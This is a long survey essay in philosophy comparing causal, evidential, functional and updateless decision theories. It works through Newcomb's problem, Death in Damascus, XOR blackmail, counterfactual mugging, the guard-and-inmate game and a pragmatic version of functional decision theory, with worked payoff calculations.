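| How the agent calculates | Chooses an act, given what she has seen | Chooses a policy, without conditioning on it |
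|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | EDT: takes both transparent boxes, cooperates with a twin | UEDT: takes one, cooperates |
| Intervening, physical causation | CDT: takes both, defects | Policy version of CDT: takes one, defects |
| Intervening, logical causation | Updateful FDT: takes both, cooperates | FDT: takes one, cooperates |

The policy version of CDT, which MacDermott and colleagues call "updateless CDT", is a different theory from UCDT. UCDT agents use logical counterfactuals, so they cooperate with an exact copy. As the table shows, an agent needs only the choice of policy to do well with transparent boxes, but she needs logical counterfactuals or conditioning to cooperate with a twin.

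The framework also helps with the definiteness test, because MacDermott and colleagues ask how an agent could learn each model. An EDT agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For the policy version of CDT, the experiment would assign policies at random instead. But nobody can say, even in principle, what observation or experiment would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that FDT agents must be given the graph, and they call the lack of a method for building it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

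### An agent who is part of a deterministic world

The best argument for the FDT graph concerns agents whose behaviour follows from their program and their inputs. Suppose such an agent follows CDT, meets a predictor who never makes a mistake, and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had she taken one box, she says she would have left with nothing, since box B was empty. But then the predictor would have made a mistake.

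Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a calculator working out 6,288 + 1,048 displays 3,159, while the sum is still 7,336. We can imagine that, but only by imagining a broken calculator. A deliberating agent normally wants to know which conclusion her reasoning should reach, not what would happen if her body failed to carry it out. If her reasoning reached a different conclusion, an accurate forecast of it would have been different too.

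This extra dependence can exist without a common cause, though a defender of CDT might suspect otherwise. Most calculators on Earth share a history, but if humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. FDT also includes ordinary causal dependence. A scribe who copies a calculator's display would write something else if the display were different, so her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively.

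Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT agents base their choices on a model that contradicts their own beliefs. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly and has told a traveller that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, but Death will be in whichever city she chooses, so an FDT agent stays and saves the $1,000.

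A CDT agent calculates as if Death's location were independent of hers. The surer she is that she will stay, the surer she is that Death will be in Damascus, and the better Aleppo looks. Joyce proposes that she settle on probabilities at which both cities look equally good, here 50.05% for Damascus and 49.95% for Aleppo. By her calculation, each city is then worth $499,500.

Someone then offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she chose her city by tossing it, she would have a real 50% chance of living. Before subtracting the $1, she values the toss at $499,500, the same as choosing without it, so she declines, even though she believes she will certainly die without the coin.

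This is stronger evidence against CDT's model than the lost $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, because one can find the agent's refusal strange without accepting FDT. She has an accurate belief about how Death's location matches her own, but her method of choosing prevents her from using it.

### The causal reply

CDT's defenders answer that an agent controls only what her act causes. When a CDT agent says that box B would still have been empty, she is working out what her act contributes, holding fixed everything it can't influence, rather than predicting what happens to people who take one box. She can accept that the predictor's model contains a perfect copy of her, but she doesn't treat the copy's decision as one she is now making, since nothing she does can affect it.

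Some critics add that FDT agents are deluded about causation, because they act as though they could control a mathematical function and events in their own past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any objection to "control" over the function would also count against a CDT agent's control over its act. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function can return only one output for a given input. CDT agents still choose by imagining acts they won't perform, and FDT agents likewise imagine outputs their function won't return.

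The reply answers the charge of delusion, but the two suppositions are not equally clear. To imagine a deterministic agent acting differently after the same past, we have to imagine a small breach of the laws of nature. The breach is physically impossible, but we can describe it without contradiction and work out what follows. We can't do this for a function that returns something other than what it returns. Defenders of FDT point out that causal counterfactuals can be unclear too. On Lewis's account, for example, we look for the possible world most similar to ours in which the agent acts differently, and there may be no fact about which world that is. CDT's counterfactuals can therefore be vague, but they are consistent, so they are still more definite than FDT's.

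The causal reply does less to explain why the CDT agent refuses the coin. It explains why her calculation departs from her beliefs, but someone who found the refusal strange probably still will.

### The evidential reply

A defender of EDT can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about copies and predictors and still deny that an agent needs a new relation to take account of them. An agent who learns what she does also learns something about what her copy does, and ordinary conditional probability expresses this. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evidentialist doesn't have to decide whether she is choosing as one physical individual or on behalf of every run of her algorithm, because evidence about what she does here is also evidence about what agents like her do in such situations. They think UEDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

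Yudkowsky and Soares object that conditioning also preserves correlations that an agent should ignore. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

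They also describe XOR blackmail, a case by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true:

- There are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

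An EDT agent who gets the letter reasons that there are no termites if she pays and that there are termites if she refuses. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even with perfect knowledge of her own desires.

UEDT agents avoid this mistake. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A policy of paying costs an average of $10,000 for termites plus $990 for the letters that arrive when there are none. A policy of refusing costs only the $10,000. Before the letter arrives, the agent's policy is no evidence about termites, so a UEDT agent refuses. She also does better in the cosmic ray problem, because the ray changes her act and not her policy. If she conditions on a policy of taking the $100, she has no reason to expect a ray. The two examples are therefore good objections to EDT but weak objections to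 UEDT.

UEDT has the same problem with definiteness as EDT, because neither can evaluate an option with probability zero. An agent who could prove what her algorithm returns would give every other output probability zero, and so could not evaluate any alternative. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski argues that FDT's difficulties with indeterminacy affect other theories too, and gives the example of an EDT agent that is a computer program and can prove too much about its own acts. Evidentialists don't need logical counterfactuals, but they do need an account of how an agent can be uncertain about the result of her own computation.

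### Supposing that a function returns something else

If a function returns "one-box" on some input, the statement that it returns "two-box" on that input is contradictory. MacAskill asks what the world would be like if such a statement were true. If 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, then either mathematics and the laws of nature would be radically different, or every statement would be true, because anything follows from a contradiction. So when he tries to imagine FDT returning a different output, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value. An agent can't use such a world to decide how many boxes to take.

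Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an agent never explores the whole impossible world. They describe her hypothetical scenarios as something like notes on scratch paper, which she makes to help her choose and then throws away. She changes one node in her graph, recalculates the nodes that depend on it, and stops. The calculation involves no claim about electrons. This is a good answer to MacAskill's picture of the valueless world, but it relies on the graph having the right arrows. The remaining difficulty is to say what makes an arrow right.

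They also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is a consistent supposition. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecast the output of her actual function. For the forecast to change, she would have to suppose that the predictor's model of her actual function behaves as if it were a model of the different one, which is again impossible.

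Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people already reason well about mathematical statements that may be contradictory. For example, nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. One answer is probably inconsistent with the axioms of mathematics, but mathematicians can discuss what would follow from either. They infer that FDT's problem is technical, not philosophical.

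This comparison seems to support the evidentialist at least as much. A mathematician who asks what follows if there are only finitely many such pairs doesn't know that this is false, so she is reasoning under uncertainty, which conditional probabilities can represent if they apply to mathematics at all. An FDT agent needs more than this, because in Newcomb's problem she is almost certain that her function returns "one-box" and still has to say what would be the case if it returned "two-box". Mathematicians do sometimes reason about statements they know to be false, but nobody has turned that practice into a general method for deciding which other facts to change.

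### Which function a physical system computes

The FDT graph also requires a fact about which things in the world compute the agent's function. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the foreign calculator's makers use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours, but if they use the sign as we do, it adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. MacAskill thinks that nothing beyond our interpretation of these two physical processes settles whether they run the same algorithm. It would then be equally arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT would have no determinate answer to Newcomb's problem.

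Most accounts of computation also allow one physical process to compute many functions at once, because its states can be matched with computational states in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function, she would have to suppose that a different output would change the economy too, even though the economy is irrelevant to her choice between boxes.

Defenders answer that an agent doesn't need to know what the minus sign means. Anyone waiting for the result of a hard sum can read either display and work out what the other will show. Similarly, if someone translated the agent's program into a language that swapped the roles of upper-case and lower-case letters, the agent could prove that the translation behaves as the original does. This reply is convincing about the calculators, and it also suggests what is wrong with the economic example. A person who already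 has a full record of the economy and of the function's outputs can always draw up a list that matches them, but the list won't help her predict either.

MacAskill's other objections concern predictors who don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. In one example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. In another, she has painted the transparent box green because she knows that the agent can't resist green things. FDT agents would apparently treat these links as mere correlations and take both boxes, even though FDT appealed to people in large part because they wanted to take one box in such problems.

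FDT's defenders can accept this verdict about nationality. A Scot who knows how the predictor works gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, just as a blue-eyed agent gains nothing by leaving it behind in Wells's Bluecomb. An EDT agent who knows her nationality would take both boxes too. MacAskill is right that FDT agents then one-box in fewer cases, but one-boxing was hard to defend in the cases this removes.

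MacAskill also worries about cases between a mere correlation and a full prediction. He imagines a series of physical processes that fill box B, starting with a simple lesion and becoming gradually more complicated, ending with a predictor who models the agent in detail. At some point in the series, FDT agents must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Any theory that allows only two acts must switch somewhere, and the switch is harmless if the difference in value between the acts shrinks smoothly to zero as the cases approach it from either side. FDT could give this answer only if it treated dependence on the agent's decision as a matter of degree, which its published version does not do.

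### The 2026 restatement and pragmatic FDT

In 2026, critics turned these objections into a dilemma about what "dependence" could mean. If dependence is statistical, the agent asks what she would expect on learning that her function returns "one-box", and her theory is a form of UEDT. She will then one-box even when the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, and she may refrain from smoking because of the lesion. But if dependence isn't statistical, the theory needs another measure of how far one function's output would change with another's, and nobody has described a plausible one.

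Restricting the statistical version to other algorithms doesn't help. Suppose a computer program checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, makes her ill and more likely to smoke. Because the program is an algorithm, the restricted version still gives her a reason not to smoke. The critics conclude that FDT has no implications, even for Newcomb's problem, unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent.

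This conclusion is too strong. When two FairBots with different code meet, each can prove how the other will act, so some programs that aren't copies do have definite links. But Newcomb's predictor usually isn't a FairBot, and the critics are right that the published theory contains no rule for that predictor.

A proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to supply a rule without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The agent follows four steps:

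1. She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected payoff.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision function.
3. For each match, she finds the choice that would be best if the matching process changed with her, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. She makes that choice if it beats the CDT act, and otherwise follows CDT.

A match is a relabelling. Let f be the agent's decision function and g the process in the world. The two match if there is a reversible way α of relabelling inputs and a reversible way β of relabelling outputs such that

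g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that matters to the decision. With the two calculators, α leaves the sum alone and β reverses the sign, so they match whatever their makers intended. The US economy may match the agent's function under some relabelling too, but she can ignore it unless she can find the relabelling and gain by acting on it.

Agents can look for matches by ordinary means. Exact copies are easy to recognise, and two chess engines with different code match if they always choose the same moves. When an agent can't inspect a process, she can test it on many inputs to see whether its output ever differs from hers. Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent takes one box when box A holds $1,000, but she would take both if it held $990,000. The forecast will change with the amount if the predictor models her reasoning, but not if he reads a gene. The program that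 checks for the lesion also fails this test, because it responds to the lesion and not to the considerations the agent weighs.

This answers much of the 2026 critique. There is a fact about whether two processes match over a range of inputs, and the agent can investigate it without supposing that any function returns something it doesn't. This reply is incomplete, because in step 3 she still supposes that a different output on this very input would change the matching process's output too. The tests don't establish that. Pragmatic FDT includes it as a rule and has the agent stop calculating before she reaches a contradiction. The procedure itself gives no argument for making this supposition instead of holding the forecast fixed, as a CDT agent does.

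The comparison in step 4 also needs repair. Suppose an agent is sure that the forecast matches her function and that she will one-box. She then believes that box B is full, and CDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so it doesn't beat the CDT act, and she falls back on two-boxing. She can avoid this by evaluating both acts under the same match. Let q be the probability that the match is real, and let r be the probability that box B is full if it isn't:

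- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × (r × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The difference is $1,000,000q − $1,000, so she should one-box whenever q is above 0.1%. The advantage of one-boxing now rises smoothly as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, which gives FDT the gradual dependence it needed to answer MacAskill's series of cases. Defenders of the proposal expect an agent usually to take both boxes against a perceptive human who judges people by instinct, but the 0.1% threshold is so low that it isn't clear she should.

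Pragmatic FDT is more applicable than the original because it allows for partial matches, as when two negotiators from the same culture respond alike to a low offer but to nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who hates exercise but would value being fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, at $1,000,000. Their FDT agent goes to the gym today because she faces essentially the same decision next week and expects to make it the same way. Strictly speaking, her inputs will differ a little next week, so she won't be running her function on the same thing. A pragmatic FDT agent can ask how likely these differences are to change what she does.

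The drawback is that an agent's skill at finding matches affects what she should do. Two agents in identical situations may rightly act differently because only one noticed that the predictor was simulating her. The procedure can also fail if a predictor targets it directly, for instance by rewarding agents who choose what they rank second. The proposal's defenders accept both consequences.

### Whether payoffs can support a picture of the agent

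Comparing FDT and CDT by their results is questionable if their agents have different ideas of what an agent is. A CDT agent uses "I" to mean a particular physical system, while an FDT agent uses it to mean an algorithm, wherever it runs. So in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, they disagree about the situation before either applies a rule for choosing. The CDT agent sees two agents in separate rooms, and the FDT agent sees one algorithm running in both. If the FDT agent gets more money, it does so because of its broader notion of an agent, so we can't use the result to judge which rule is better.

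In an analogous case from ethics, two people both believe that only pleasure matters but disagree about which animals are conscious. They will often recommend different acts. Nobody would settle their disagreement by having each person count the pleasure their own recommendations produced and then comparing the totals.

Good payoffs also can't justify the broader notion of an agent. Suppose followers of a "genetic decision theory" identify an agent with her genes. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, a follower cooperates because she reasons that both players are the same agent and so will do the same thing. If her twin reasons the same way, each gets more than either of two CDT agents would. This is no reason to think that we are our genes, and the money that FDT agents make against copies is likewise no reason to think that we are algorithms.

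One reply is that genetic decision theory makes its followers lose in other cases. If twins share their genes but follow different theories, the one who follows genetic decision theory may cooperate while her twin defects. With Topper's payoffs, she gets 1 and her twin gets 10. FDT can't fail this way with exact copies, because one function can't return two outputs for the same input. So perhaps payoffs can show that a theory represents the agent badly.

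But the genetic agent loses because she has a false belief about her twin. We could have discovered this by watching how twins behave, without comparing payoffs. Payoffs are useful here only as a sign of inaccurate prediction, and a difference in payoffs between FDT and CDT isn't such a sign. A CDT agent can predict perfectly that her copy will do whatever she does. She still defects, and correctly predicts that both will defect.

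Another suggestion is to simulate a world full of predictors, hitchhikers and copies, and compare how well agents following each theory do in it. The result would depend on the mix of problems, as it did in the earlier comparisons. Even if FDT agents did best under every mix, a critic could say that the simulation had tested the notion of an agent and the rule for choosing together, so we couldn't tell which of them explained the agents' success.

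A defender of FDT might instead hold that any acceptable account of agency must imply cooperation with an exact copy. This is a legitimate argument, but it doesn't depend on the payoffs, because we can check directly whether an account implies such cooperation.

The objection is therefore a reason to choose one picture of the agent first and then compare all the theories within it. This changes some familiar comparisons, such as the smoking lesion. An EDT agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm can reason that she would be smoking because her theory recommends it. The people in the statistics smoked for other reasons, so their cancer rates are little evidence about her own risk, and she smokes. FDT's supposed advantage over EDT disappears when both agents use the same picture.

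Theories that represent the agent differently can still be compared by performance. An engineer can build an agent based on each theory and compare their scores, because their payoffs are measured in the same units. But she can't use the difference in scores as evidence that one theory represents the agent correctly.

### Whether adequacy requires a view of what choice is

The test of coverage is less neutral than it sounds, because it is hard to apply without deciding what a choice is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act can have physical effects, correlate with her predisposition, and result from a function that the predictor has also computed. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can agree that all these relations hold, but they disagree about which ones an agent should let vary when she compares her options.

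The CDT graph contains everything that depends on a choice if a choice is a bodily movement at a particular time and place, in which case FDT's extra arrow is a mistake. But if a choice is the conclusion of a piece of reasoning, the CDT graph omits the other places where that reasoning occurs. An evidentialist can avoid taking sides, but she has to accept that what an act indicates is relevant to choosing it, even when the act has no influence on what it indicates. We can't determine by observation which of these views is right, because they don't conflict about anything we could observe.

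The other tests depend less on such a view. On definiteness, CDT has consistent counterfactuals, and EDT and UEDT have well-defined conditional probabilities as long as the agent is uncertain about what she will do. FDT agents still lack a method for finding out what their graph should contain. On applicability, EDT and UEDT agents can allow for imperfect copies by weakening a correlation, while an FDT agent needs something like the pragmatic version's partial matches. Someone who cared only about these two tests would rank FDT last.

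Someone who thinks of choice as the conclusion of reasoning may reasonably resist that ranking. She can say that physicists often used concepts before anyone defined them well, and that a vague representation of a real dependence is better than a precise model that omits it. She can cite the coin in Damascus as a case where the omission matters. A CDT defender will deny that anything has been omitted, and so will see no reason to accept the vagueness.

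## Functional and updateless causal decision theory compared by both methods

FDT and UCDT both rely on logical counterfactuals, so any unclarity in these counterfactuals counts equally against both theories. An agent who follows the 2017 formula for FDT takes her observation as given and asks what would happen if her decision function returned a particular act in response to it. A UCDT agent instead asks what would happen if her algorithm returned a particular policy, which specifies an act for every observation she might have made, and evaluates the outcomes using her prior probabilities.

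Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat this as a deep disagreement. They explain in a footnote that agents in their preferred version of FDT also choose among policies, which makes a difference in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the problems they discuss. For this comparison, that version is the same theory as UCDT, so the remaining differences are mostly between the FDT rule they published and the one they prefer.

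The names are a poor guide to which kind of counterfactual a theory uses. Another footnote in the 2017 paper describes an evidential version of FDT, which would condition on the function's output if anyone could define probabilities conditional on logically false statements. Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, does not endorse FDT's causal-style graphs. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he hopes for an approach based on conditioning.

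### What the printed formula does with an observation

A CDT agent responds to an observation by conditioning on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent responds by changing which variable she intervenes on. If she sees that box B is full, for example, she varies her function's output for the input "full". The formula does not require her to discard the cases in which she would have seen something else.

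Their treatment of the transparent boxes doesn't quite match this. The expression they ask the agent to maximise contains an extra term, "OBS = full", for the observation that box B is full. If she conditions on that term, the box is full whatever her function returns, so she takes both. But the calculation that follows ignores the extra term. It averages over accurate and inaccurate forecasts, including cases in which she would have found box B empty. If q is the probability that she takes both boxes when box B is empty, her options on seeing it full are worth:

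- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is ahead by at least $979,010 for every value of q. The published rule therefore recommends one-boxing, but only if we delete one of its terms. The mistaken term matters because the general formula for expected utility also allows probabilities to depend on the observation. A reader who took this to mean conditioning on the observation would arrive at the "updateful" FDT in MacDermott and colleagues' table, which recommends taking both boxes.

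The calculation also shows why the printed rule often works without referring to policies. The agent's response to an empty box appears only as q, and the best response to a full box is the same for every q. She can safely choose the parts of her policy one at a time as long as the best choice for each part does not depend on the others.

### Counterfactual mugging, round after round

Since repetition can give even a CDT agent a reason to pay, a programmer who wanted to keep the original problem would have to use a fresh copy of the agent in each round, with no memory of earlier rounds, and have the predictor make every forecast from a copy saved at the start. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

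| Coin | Share of rounds | Agent disposed to pay | Agent disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | ½ | $10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | ½ | −$100 | $0 |
| Average per round | | $4,950 | $0 |

One reward is worth a hundred payments, so over ten rounds payers finish behind refusers only if every toss lands tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If her forecasts are right with probability a, payers average $5,000a − $50 and refusers average $5,000(1 − a), so payers do better whenever a is above 50.5%.

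In counterfactual mugging, UCDT agents pay, and so do FDT agents if they don't condition on tails. FDT's supporters seem to intend this, because *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains that FDT and updateless theories superseded Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, whose followers refuse to pay. On this reading, counterfactual mugging separates FDT and UCDT from the version of FDT that conditions on tails, but not from each other.

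Yet every agent who sees tails would be $100 richer if she refused. If the same person plays all the rounds and keeps the total, her winnings soon cover this small loss. If each round involves a different person, half of those willing to pay lose $100 and receive nothing, while the winnings go to people whose coins landed heads. The $4,950 is then an average across people, and someone who has seen tails can fairly ask why it should guide her.

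### The guard and the inmate

Neither problem so far distinguishes the printed rule from the preferred one. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* presents a game meant to do so. Someone clones a deterministic agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, randomly making one the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her own role but cannot communicate with the other. The guard always gets one point more than the inmate would in the same position. Each cell lists the inmate's payoff first and the guard's second.

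| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In an ordinary dilemma against an exact copy, both players run the same function on the same input. Here the inputs differ. The guard's act is the function's output for "guard", and the inmate's is its output for "inmate". A function can return different acts for different roles, so neither output depends on the other. The essay concludes that an FDT agent in the guard's role will treat the inmate's act as fixed. Defecting then gains her 2 points if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so they get 0 and −1 when they could have had 4 and 3.

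The author accepts that the two outputs may both come from some deeper computation, such as the agent's general way of thinking about dilemmas, but points out that the FDT agent's calculation would still leave out this link. The agent intervenes on the output for her own role, and an intervention cuts every arrow leading into the variable it sets, including any from the deeper computation.

However, the conclusion does not follow if the agent really leaves her observation out of the score, as the author assumes for the sake of argument. Before she learned her role, she was equally likely to be the guard or the inmate. If her function returned "cooperate" for guards, she would cooperate if she were the guard, and her clone would cooperate with her if she were the inmate. Her expected payoff is therefore the average of the two numbers in a cell:

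| | Function returns "cooperate" for guards | Function returns "defect" for guards |
|---|---|---|
| Returns "cooperate" for inmates | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Returns "defect" for inmates | 0.5 | −0.5 |

"Cooperate" is the better output for guards whatever the function returns for inmates, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. An FDT agent who doesn't condition on her role cooperates. She defects only if she conditions on it, and in that case she also takes both transparent boxes. The game therefore reveals no additional defect in the printed rule. Defenders must use the same reading of the formula for both problems, and the reading that wins the agent the million also gets her the 3.5 in this game.

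A simpler game does reveal a flaw in the rule as printed. Two copies of an agent wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue, and each must press button A or button B. Each gets $10 if they press different buttons, and nothing otherwise. The agent in the red room compares possible outputs of her decision function for "red" while holding fixed her expectations about its output for "blue". If she thinks the output for "blue" is equally likely to be A or B, each button has an expected value of $5, so the formula ranks them equally. If she breaks ties by pressing A, her copy does too, and they get nothing.

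A UCDT agent compares policies. The policy "A in the red room, B in the blue room" earns $10, and so does its opposite. She has to break a tie here too, but her copy makes the same comparison and breaks the tie the same way, so both follow the same winning policy. An FDT agent could also succeed if she already expected her function to return B for "blue", but then someone must have given her that expectation. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* notes that Wei Dai found this kind of problem in an early version of his theory and responded by having agents choose policies instead of acts.

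A commenter on the essay pointed to the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer policies, and the author accepted the correction. An FDT agent who chooses a policy intervenes on a node upstream of all her responses, which solves both games. In general, given the same graph and prior, a UCDT agent's expected score under that prior is never lower than that of an agent who picks her responses separately, because the UCDT agent has compared every combination of responses the other agent could end up with.

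### Whether a theory should endorse itself

The essay's title refers to a criterion that Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and CDT fails because CDT agents able to rewrite themselves would adopt a different theory, son-of-CDT. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this result and think that an agent can rationally plan one thing and later do another. Yudkowsky and Soares reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They also argue that if committing to an act is rational, so is predictably behaving as though one had committed to it.

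The printed version of FDT fails by this criterion. An agent who knew she would wake up in a coloured room would want to decide in advance what to press in a room of each colour, but the printed rule doesn't let her. A UCDT agent has no such reason to change.

However, the criterion assumes that the agent can foresee the kinds of problem she will meet, and that these problems respond only to her behaviour. For example, a UCDT agent who learned in time about the rich eccentric who pays followers of CDT would switch to CDT. The criterion also judges each theory by that theory's own standards, so a rule that prohibited its followers from ever changing it would pass, however badly they fared.

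UCDT agents pass partly for a similar reason. They score every option, including adopting another theory, from one fixed prior. A later observation can change what they do but not the prior they judge by, so it can't make them reject their earlier plans. Self-endorsement therefore shows that a theory is stable, but anyone who doubts that agents should judge by their prior will want a separate argument, because the fact that UCDT agents always do so doesn't show that they should.

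### Whether ignoring an observation misdescribes the situation

When a UCDT agent considers paying the $100, she knows that the coin landed tails, but she still gives heads a weight of one half. A critic might say that she has an inaccurate model of her situation, which would count against UCDT on conceptual adequacy.

This charge is mistaken if it is about her beliefs, because agents who choose by their prior can still use what they learn, as in the sandwich example. Suppose that after the toss, someone offers her a $1 ticket that pays $3 if the coin landed heads. A policy of buying it on seeing tails can only lose money, so if she sees tails she declines, as anyone would.

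So the updateless agent changes the standpoint from which she evaluates her options, but not her description of the world. The implications for adequacy are less clear. Her model includes a real relation between her and the predictor, because the $10,000 depended on how she would respond to tails. An agent who conditions on tails leaves this relation out of her calculation because nobody will now receive the $10,000. Both agents can describe the predictor, the coin and the offer correctly. They disagree about whether a possibility that did not come about is part of the situation they are deciding in, and more accurate information about the predictor would not settle that.

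In *coherent care*, Abram Demski argues against reconciling updateless and ordinary theories by saying that they answer different questions, one about policies and the other about acts. He distinguishes a decision-point, which consists of an agent's beliefs, goals and available acts at a moment, from a decision problem, which takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns a result. A problem may call the procedure at several decision-points, as when a predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box. On Demski's account, we judge a procedure by how well it does on average in the problem, and updateless agents do best.

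For the comparison to be fair, Demski wants problems to be "calibrated", meaning that the agent's beliefs match what happens when her procedure is in the problem. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT agents, because they would all smoke and the statistics they had heard would be false. The transparent boxes are harder to classify. Under a strict standard, the predictor is not allowed to imagine an agent who is certain that she sees a full box when no such box exists. The imagined agent can know only that the box appears full, and must allow that she may be imaginary. An agent who updates can then often find the profitable choice. Under a looser standard, the predictor can imagine observations that never occur, and updatelessness becomes valuable. Demski prefers the looser standard because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine concluding that the two are equally general.

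His other argument appeals to what an agent is. The parts of an animal serve common purposes, and good advice should not set an agent's decisions against one another. One way he suggests to make this precise is to ask whether some other procedure would be better by the preferences at one decision-point and no worse by those at any other. Mutual defection between the guard and the inmate clearly fails this test, since both would prefer mutual cooperation. But the test favors neither policy in counterfactual mugging, because an agent who had seen heads would want to have the paying policy and an agent who has seen tails wants the refusing one. Demski doesn't regard the test as the only way to express the idea, but a defender of updatelessness needs a stronger version of it to justify paying.

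### Which prior to use

An agent who updates needs only her current beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, which the problem she faces doesn't provide. Demski considers this a drawback of updateless theories. These theories identify the best procedure for a given problem, but no single procedure is best for every such problem, because different problems require different priors.

In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying has a positive expected value if the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101, as it is for a fair coin. But suppose the predictor instead uses the millionth digit of π, calling an even digit heads and an odd digit tails. If the agent's prior includes all of arithmetic, it gives "even" a probability of 0 or 1, and she will not pay if the digit is odd. If her prior includes only what she could work out in a minute, it may give "even" a probability of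 ½, and she will pay. Neither the physics of the coin nor the rules of probability determine how much mathematics her prior should include.

She can't forget all her logical knowledge, because she has to reason to work out that the predictor's forecast depends on her policy, and reasoning teaches her logical facts. So she needs a prior that contains enough mathematics for her to find the links between her and the predictor, but not enough to determine the digit. In the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a commenter cites a 2023 draft by Martín Soto for the claim that complete updatelessness about logic seems impossible. A workable version of UCDT would therefore have to be only partly updateless about logic, and nobody has given a generally accepted rule for how updateless it should be.

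The prior matters in the guard and inmate game too. Suppose that before the cloning, the original agent expects to be the guard with probability r, and that both copies care only about what the original gets. Cooperating in both roles is then worth 3 + r to her. Defecting as the guard and cooperating as the inmate is worth 11r − 5, which is more if r is above 80%. Similarly, if r is below 20%, she should cooperate as the guard and defect as the inmate. Cooperating in both roles is the best policy only if r is between 20% and 80%.

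Demski thinks this drawback is small for agents with a built-in prior. It is larger for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn, because an early prior may be unable to express what they now care about. He mentions one possible remedy, storing the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs and allowing both to change. This would make UCDT more practical, but an agent that may revise its prior after any observation is no longer strictly updateless.

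The published version of FDT needs a prior for the same reason, as long as its followers don't condition on their observations. But it requires less calculation than UCDT. After ten yes-or-no observations, an agent could have seen any of 1,024 sequences. If two acts are available, a UCDT agent has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits, while an FDT agent compares only the two acts for the sequence she has seen. UCDT agents would need shortcuts for all but the smallest problems.

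### Kollin's argument about similar algorithms

Shortcuts bring back the doubt about near-copies, which applies to both theories. It comes from the LessWrong essay that supplied the formula for UCDT. In the version that Kollin published as *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, the argument runs as follows:

1. The ideal version of UCDT is equivalent to a huge table that assigns an act to every situation.
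2. No real agent can compute the whole table, so each one approximates it, for instance by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb.
3. Two agents with different resources will approximate it differently. Their tables differ somewhere, so strictly speaking they run two functions.
4. Both functions derive from the ideal one, but neither derives from the other. On a graph, they are separate nodes below a common ancestor.
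5. When a UCDT agent supposes a different output for her own function, she changes nothing about the other agent's. She therefore gains by defecting, whatever the other does, and so does her opponent.
6. A UEDT agent conditions on her output instead. Since both functions imitate the same ideal, learning that hers returns "cooperate" makes it more likely that the other one does too. If the link is strong enough, she cooperates.

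FDT's printed formula makes step 3 even easier to reach. An FDT agent intervenes on a node labelled with her own probabilities and graph, so two agents who run identical code but hold slightly different beliefs intervene on different nodes.

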